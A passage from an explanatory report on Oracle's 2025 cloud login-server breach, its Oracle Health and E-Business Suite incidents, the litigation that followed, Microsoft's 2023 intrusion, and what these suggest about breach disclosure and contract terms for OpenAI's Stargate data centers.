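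Another problem with Oracle's account is that its email discussed user names and passwords but not the Java KeyStore files or Enterprise Manager keys that the security firms had listed, a mismatch The Stack also noted. If one of those keys could decrypt the SSO passwords, the encryption would offer little protection. The hacker apparently had both the key files and the encrypted passwords but still couldn't decrypt the passwords, so the right key may have been missing from the files or protected by its own password. Other keys could still have helped an attacker impersonate a server or read its traffic if the companies using them hadn't replaced them.

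Oracle concluded in its email that, because the passwords weren't usable, the hacker "was not able to access any customer environments or customer data". Unusable passwords alone don't prove that. CybelAngel's source described a web shell on the server, which would have let the intruder run commands there without any customer's password. Oracle may have had other evidence that the intruder went no further, such as login records, but it didn't mention any in the email.

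Neither CloudSEK nor CybelAngel identified a customer whose systems were accessed with the stolen credentials. On the evidence so far, the passwords were probably not immediately usable, though weak ones may have become usable later.

### Two other Oracle incidents in 2025

Criminals stole data from two other kinds of Oracle system that year. News reports and lawsuits sometimes mention all three incidents together, but the systems and causes were different:

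| | Cloud login servers | Oracle Health | E-Business Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Old login servers, probably part of Oracle Cloud Classic | Old Cerner servers holding patient records | Business software that Oracle's customers used |
| Reported start | January or February 2025 | January 22, 2025 | July 2025 |
| Reported cause | An old flaw in Oracle's software | Stolen customer credentials | A previously unknown flaw in the software |
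| Attacker | "rose87168" | Unconfirmed | Cl0p, an extortion group |
| Main data taken | User names, encrypted passwords and keys | Medical and personal information | Personal and financial information |

Oracle Health is the medical records business that Oracle created after buying Cerner. According to a complaint described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health sued over alleged data breach affecting US hospitals*, the intruder reached Cerner servers that Oracle had not yet moved to its cloud, and Oracle discovered the breach around February 20, 2025. But Landi (2026) reported in *Oracle Health data breach in 2025 compromised data of 20M people* that the original breach notice gave the date as early March.

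In October 2026, a filing with the Texas attorney general put the number of victims at nearly 20 million, according to *Texas AG Says Oracle Health’s 2025 Breach Affected 20M Individuals* (Ofonagoro, 2026). That was far above the counts in earlier filings and patient notices (Kovacs, 2026, *Oracle Health Data Breach Tally Climbs to Nearly 20 Million*). This breach had far more known victims than the one at the login servers. Both breaches involved old systems and may have begun in January, but SecurityWeek described them as apparently unrelated.

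The E-Business Suite thefts involved a flaw in Oracle's software, not a break-in at Oracle's own cloud. Companies and universities use the suite for jobs such as finance and personnel. Cl0p exploited the flaw, which let an attacker run commands on a customer's system without logging in. Security specialists rated its severity 9.8 out of 10.

According to Arete's *Oracle Vulnerability Exploited by Cl0p*, Oracle first said that the attacks affected customers who had not installed its July 2025 updates. On October 4 it issued an emergency fix for a newly discovered flaw, so some customers who had installed the July updates on time were still exposed. Unlike in the cloud breach, Oracle publicly told customers which flaw to fix.

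### Lawsuits and official findings up to late 2026

Most of the later litigation concerns E-Business Suite, though the name of the combined case, *In re Oracle Corporation Data Breach Litigation*, doesn't make that clear. A federal court in the Western District of Texas combined 34 proposed class actions (suits a few people bring on behalf of many others with similar complaints) in January 2026, according to Cohen & Malad's *Lynn Toops Named to Leadership in Oracle Data Breach Class Action*. One early plaintiff, Patricia Eagan, alleged that Oracle had weak security and gave notice too late (Bloomberg Law's *Oracle’s July Data Breach Exposed Customers’ Data, Suit Says* (2025)).

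Oracle's customers have been sued too. *Dartmouth Oracle Data Breach Settlement* (Levine, 2026) reports that Dartmouth College agreed to pay $750,000 to settle the claims against it, while denying wrongdoing. The court scheduled a final approval hearing for November 5, 2026. The settlement doesn't resolve claims against Oracle. People were still filing new cases in August, when MLex's *Oracle, Estee Lauder hit with data breach negligence suit following cyberattack* (2026) reported one against both companies.

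In 2026 Judge Beth Phillips of the Western District of Missouri let a negligence claim over the Oracle Health breach proceed, finding that the company plausibly owed patients a duty to protect their information (Rankiteo's *Oracle Health Stuck With Negligence Claim From Data Breach Suit*). At this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so Phillips did not decide whether Oracle Health had been negligent. In another case over the same breach, a court held that health care organizations can't hand off their duty to protect data to a vendor, according to Paubox. Hospitals may therefore be liable for the breach along with Oracle.

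Michael Toikach, a Florida resident, filed a proposed class action against Oracle in the Western District of Texas in March 2025. According to Jones, a reporter at The Register, the suit covered two alleged breaches, including the cloud breach at the login servers, and one of its main claims was that Oracle had failed to notify victims within the 60 days that Texas law allows. If Oracle learned of the cloud breach only in late February, as CybelAngel's source said, those 60 days had not yet passed when Toikach sued.

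No ruling in Toikach's case and no regulator's findings about the cloud breach appear to be public. A trial or a regulator's report could settle much of the dispute, because Oracle would probably have to produce its server logs and the dates on the stolen records.

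## What the breach suggests about Oracle as an operator

The 2025 breach could lead OpenAI to conclude that Oracle's technical security at Stargate is weak, or that Oracle would be slow or evasive about reporting a break-in there. The evidence for the second conclusion is better. The intruder reached old login servers with no known connection to Abilene, but the executives and lawyers who decide what Oracle tells its customers probably handle incidents across the whole company.

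### From the breach to weak security at Abilene

The first argument has four steps:

1. Oracle left a login server on the internet with a flaw it could have fixed years earlier.
2. Company-wide habits caused this, such as slow patching or poor records of old systems.
3. The same habits affect the systems that run the Abilene servers.
4. An intruder is therefore more likely to get into Abilene than OpenAI would otherwise have assumed.

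The first step is well supported. If the flaw was in Oracle Access Manager, as TechRadar's *Oracle quietly confirms public cloud data breach, customer data stolen* also suggests, Oracle failed to install its own fix.

The Oracle Health breach gives the second step some support. In early 2025, intruders were in two old Oracle systems built by different companies. This could mean that Oracle neglects systems it plans to retire, but many large companies do the same, so such neglect wouldn't clearly set Oracle apart.

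The E-Business Suite thefts are much weaker evidence because they reflect how Oracle writes software, not how it maintains its own cloud.

The third step is the weakest. Abilene's servers are new and run on a different platform, and nobody has shown a route from the old login servers into OCI. OCI is also among the examples of good design in the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which compared how large cloud companies check logins. The Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents, listed OCI because each customer must sign its requests with its own pair of keys. However, the Board got this information from Oracle, and the design protects against forged logins, not unpatched servers.

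Oracle's employees could still link the old systems to the new ones. Those at Abilene probably use some company-wide systems, such as email and repair tickets. An intruder in one of those systems might learn enough to impersonate an administrator. CISA warned that attackers use stolen credentials to gain more privileges and move through a network. But Oracle's physical security keys should stop someone who has only a password.

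Abilene will also age under Oracle, which has a 15-year lease on the buildings and still rents out chips elsewhere that are at least four years old. The login server, too, belonged to a platform that was once current. The breach is therefore better evidence of how Oracle might look after Abilene in the 2030s, when newer sites may get more of its attention, than of how secure the site is today.

### From Oracle's statements to doubts about its future reports

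The second argument is about what Oracle said after the breach:

1. Oracle publicly denied a breach of "Oracle Cloud" while a hacker was selling credentials from login servers that Oracle ran.
2. Some customers learned more by phone, but the written account came 17 days after the denial.
3. Oracle would have similar reasons to say little about a break-in at Stargate.
4. The same people and policies would shape its response.
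5. Oracle might therefore tell OpenAI late, or leave out something important.

In its denial, Oracle added that the published credentials were not for Oracle Cloud, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Insurance Journal (2025). Customers who believed this had little reason to change their passwords, a step CISA later advised.

Oracle Health's customers had a similar experience. Oracle Health apparently discovered its breach in February 2025. It informed one hospital group in March (AdventHealth's *Oracle Health Data Incident*), another in April (ChristianaCare's *Notice of Oracle Health/Cerner Security Incident*) and a third only in October (CHRISTUS Health's *Notice of Oracle Health/Cerner Security Incident*).

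Mosaic Life Care, another hospital group, first heard from an unknown person who claimed to have its patients' information. It checked the files on April 29, asked Oracle Health about them, and got confirmation on May 2. Oracle Health sent it a list of affected patients on June 6. ChristianaCare waited until September 29 for its list, and AdventHealth until October 31.

Part of this delay arose because federal investigators asked Oracle Health and the hospitals to wait before telling patients. But that request doesn't explain why Oracle Health told one hospital group in March and another in October. Oracle Health may have needed months to work out whose records the intruder had taken, especially for CHRISTUS Health, which had used its services in the past. It confirmed Mosaic's files within days of being shown them, though, so it could answer quickly when a customer asked about specific files.

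Oracle Health also said each hospital had to decide whether the breach was reportable to the federal health department, according to The HIPAA Journal. Hospitals have their own legal duties, but they needed facts that only Oracle Health had. After a break-in at Abilene, OpenAI could also need facts that only Oracle has.

Oracle has been more open about flaws in the software it sells. In June 2026 it issued emergency guidance on a critical flaw in PeopleSoft, its personnel and administration software, after attackers had used it in a campaign against universities (Ofonagoro (2026), in *Oracle Warns PeopleSoft Customers After Critical Zero-Day Exploited*). This counts only a little in Oracle's favor, because customers who run PeopleSoft themselves have to install the fix, so Oracle has to tell them about it. If someone broke into the control plane at Abilene, Oracle could fix the problem without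 telling anyone.

Plaintiffs in one of two lawsuits over the July 2025 attack accused Oracle and some of its corporate customers of "a strategy of silence", according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Facing Two New Class Actions Over Customer Data Breach* (2025). No court appears to have ruled on that accusation.

OpenAI has advantages that a hospital lacks. It may account for nearly half of Oracle's contracted future revenue, so Oracle would risk a great deal by hiding a theft that OpenAI later discovered. OpenAI also monitors its own logins, files and outgoing traffic, and its contract with Oracle presumably requires Oracle to report break-ins. Even in 2025, Oracle privately told some customers more than it told the press.

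These advantages don't fully answer the argument, because OpenAI can't monitor the layers below its own. An intruder who used Oracle's management network to alter firmware might leave no trace in OpenAI's records. A contract that requires notice of a "confirmed" breach would let Oracle wait until it was certain. And the value of the contract gives Oracle reason to delay bad news as well as to be honest.

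### How far one incident should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much difference the two kinds of evidence should make. It multiplies the odds someone gave a claim beforehand by a ratio: how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false. The percentages below are invented for illustration:

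| Claim | Starting estimate | Chance of this evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's technical security at Abilene is weak | 20% | 45% | 30% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Oracle would report a break-in late or misleadingly | 20% | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |

For the second claim, 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 4, which is 3 chances in 7, or 43 percent.

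The first ratio is small because companies with good security also forget old servers. The second is larger because a company that normally reports plainly would be less likely to issue a broad denial and narrow it later. Someone who initially gave the second claim a 5 percent chance of being true would raise that to only 14 percent, and someone who gave it 50 percent would raise that to 75.

Other evidence changes the estimate in the same way. If the Oracle Health notices have a ratio of 1.5, the estimate rises from 43 percent to 53. If the PeopleSoft warning has a ratio of 0.8, the estimate then falls to 47. But the Oracle Health notices deserve less weight if the same few people managed both incidents, because the notices would then partly repeat the evidence from the first incident.

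These estimates would justify spending money on precautions, but not calling Oracle untrustworthy. Even a 14 percent chance of a late or misleading report matters when the loss could be an unreleased model.

### How Microsoft handled its 2023 breach

Microsoft is a useful comparison because it once planned to be the intermediary between Oracle and OpenAI at Abilene. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read email that 22 organizations and more than 500 people kept in Microsoft's cloud. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate".

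The hackers had stolen a signing key, which let them create login tokens that Microsoft's systems accepted as genuine. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let the hackers use it to open business and government mailboxes too.

Microsoft's case is relevant to the claim that Oracle's old platform can't endanger OCI. Microsoft also separated two services, but an old key worked across that boundary because of a flaw Microsoft had missed. Nobody has found a similar flaw between Oracle's platforms, but OpenAI could reasonably ask Oracle how it has tested the separation.

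The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, through an alert its staff had written for a log of mailbox access. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers with a premium service. The Commerce Department hadn't paid for it, so it couldn't review what the hackers had done before Microsoft turned the log on. A customer's own monitoring can therefore catch what a cloud company misses, but only if the company provides the right records. Oracle may have done better than Microsoft at detection, since it reportedly noticed its 2025 breach before the ransom demand.

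Microsoft announced the intrusion on July 11, 2023, less than four weeks after the State Department contacted it. Its later explanation was much less reliable. On September 6 it wrote that the hackers had probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Microsoft soon realized it had no evidence that any crash dump contained the key, and acknowledged the error to the Board in November. It had told the Board that the errors were "not material", and didn't correct the public statement until March 12, 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly.

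Microsoft and Oracle both left customers with a misleading picture. Microsoft admitted that hackers had entered its cloud but did not correct its wrong explanation for six months, while Oracle disputed whether the affected servers counted as its cloud.

Microsoft's failings are also better documented because it cooperated with a government investigation that interviewed 20 organizations. Nobody appears to have published a similar investigation of Oracle, and one might have made Oracle look better or worse than the press coverage does.

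Microsoft announced a security program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. Two months later it disclosed that a group the US government links to Russian intelligence had read its corporate email, and later found that the group had accessed some source code. Robert Joyce, a member of the Board, nevertheless wrote of "significant effort" at Microsoft to improve its basic security (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*).

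OpenAI wouldn't have avoided the problem by choosing Microsoft over Oracle for Abilene. In practice it depends on both companies, because its models normally go to Microsoft's data centers once they are released.

### Who must tell whom

No single disclosure rule covers every company at a Stargate site:

| Rule or agreement | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
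| SEC rule on cybersecurity incidents | Publicly traded companies, including Oracle | Incidents the company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgment | The public |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier AI developers, including OpenAI | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State officials or another suitable authority |
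| Oracle's contract with OpenAI | Oracle | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | OpenAI |
| The Abilene building lease | The Crusoe-led venture | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Oracle |
| The SB Energy leases | SB Energy | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | OpenAI |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies that sell shares to the American public to describe the nature, scope and timing of any material cybersecurity incident (Sivesind, 2025, *New U.S. SEC Cybersecurity Rules Require Prompt Disclosures*). An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Oracle makes that judgment first, and its four days to disclose start only once it decides the incident is material. A theft that threatened OpenAI's contract could easily be material, but a break-in that Oracle thought it had contained might not be.

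The rule protects investors, so it doesn't require Oracle to tell OpenAI first. Crusoe and SB Energy don't have to file these reports, because Crusoe is privately held, as was SB Energy in November 2026. SB Energy would have to start filing them once its shares were publicly traded.

The SEC's rule may not last in its present form. In April 2026, five banking and financial trade associations sent the agency a letter asking it to rescind or narrow the rule, according to Free Writings. ICBA, the community bankers' association, which signed the letter, says the groups argued that detailed disclosures can help attackers.

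California's SB 53 puts its duties on the company that develops the model. Both of its reporting deadlines run from when the developer discovers the incident (Mayer Brown, 2025), so if Oracle found an intruder and didn't tell OpenAI, OpenAI's 15 days wouldn't begin. A company has no reporting duty under the law just because it rents out the servers, as Oracle does, or is the landlord. Members of the public may also report incidents (CounselStack's copy of the statute), so an Oracle technician could contact the state voluntarily.

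A theft of model weights may not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53 until someone uses the stolen copy to hurt people. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists categories that include unauthorized tampering with a model that causes serious harm, but not theft alone. SB 53 does require large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, according to Brookings.

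Even when OpenAI reports an incident, outsiders may not hear about it. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. State officials may share them with the governor, the legislature and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Ordinary breach-notification laws probably wouldn't require OpenAI to disclose a theft of model weights, because they mostly protect personal information.

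### The auditors that AI companies promised to hire

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Oracle, Crusoe, SB Energy and Microsoft are not among them. The auditors are to "monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story published by The Jerusalem Post. The companies also promised internal controls to keep their models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.

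An auditor could therefore do everything the agreement calls for without inspecting a data center. OpenAI could ask its auditor to examine how OpenAI protects weights on rented servers, but the auditor would need Oracle's permission to inspect the management network. Nvidia's pledge doesn't give an auditor access to the Ohio campus either, because Nvidia guarantees the lease there and supplies the chips but doesn't run the building.

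The pledges are voluntary, and the companies set no date for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By January 31, 2027, each company is supposed to have minimum standards for its controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. OpenAI's board could use that review to ask what its auditor can and can't check at Oracle's sites.

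### Contract terms that would help

Since the law leaves most of this to the companies, OpenAI's best protection is its contracts. It may already have some of these terms with Oracle:

| Term | What it would require of Oracle | Past problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Early written notice | Tell OpenAI within 24 hours of suspecting a relevant break-in | Oracle told some cloud customers by phone and sent a written account later |
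| A broad definition of an incident | Include older platforms, employee accounts and suppliers that could affect OpenAI's servers | Oracle's denial turned on what "Oracle Cloud" meant |
| Prompt corrections | Separate known facts from guesses, and correct mistakes within a few days | Microsoft left a wrong explanation in place for six months |
| Shared logs | Send OpenAI a live copy of every administrative action on its servers | The Commerce Department couldn't review earlier activity |
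| Long retention | Keep important logs for years | Microsoft couldn't determine how hackers got its key |
| Audit rights | Let OpenAI or its auditor inspect the management network and test its controls | Outsiders couldn't check Oracle's claims about OCI |
| Duties for suppliers | Require Crusoe and other contractors to report to Oracle just as quickly | A landlord's delay would become OpenAI's delay |

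The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended several of these practices to all cloud companies. It said they should give customers free logs of all access to their business data, including the company's own access, going back at least six months. For systems that protect the most powerful keys, it recommended keeping logs for at least two years after a key expires, and perhaps ten years for some records. It also urged companies to report suspected attacks by foreign governments to the US government even when no law requires it. These recommendations aren't binding, so OpenAI would have to negotiate for them.

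Oracle's deadline for notifying OpenAI should start when Oracle first suspects a break-in, not when it confirms one. Some early notices will be false alarms, which OpenAI's security staff would have to sort through. The companies could reduce that work by agreeing in advance which systems matter and by keeping the first notice short, with details to follow.

The contract should also cover police requests to keep an incident out of the news. Investigators may have good reasons for asking, but OpenAI could still need to move a model or cut a connection that day. Oracle could promise to notify a few named people at OpenAI whenever the law allows, even while both companies say nothing publicly.

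Shared logs would do the most to reduce OpenAI's reliance on Oracle's own reports, because OpenAI gets a notice only if Oracle detects the intruder and decides to report it. With a live copy of the logs, OpenAI's staff could look for an administrator who restarted a server without a repair ticket, or firmware that changed outside a planned update. The copy should go to storage that Oracle can't edit, so that an intruder in Oracle's systems couldn't erase it.

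Logs can be incomplete, and a skilled intruder might switch off the program that records them. OpenAI could test the logs by arranging harmless exercises with a few senior people at Oracle. One of them could restart an idle server at an unannounced time, and OpenAI could then check whether the restart appeared in the log and how quickly its staff noticed.

At the SB Energy sites, OpenAI may control the servers' logs itself. It would still need its landlord's records of who opened which doors and who changed the cooling controls, and it could make providing them a condition of each Ohio lease before the first building opens in 2028.
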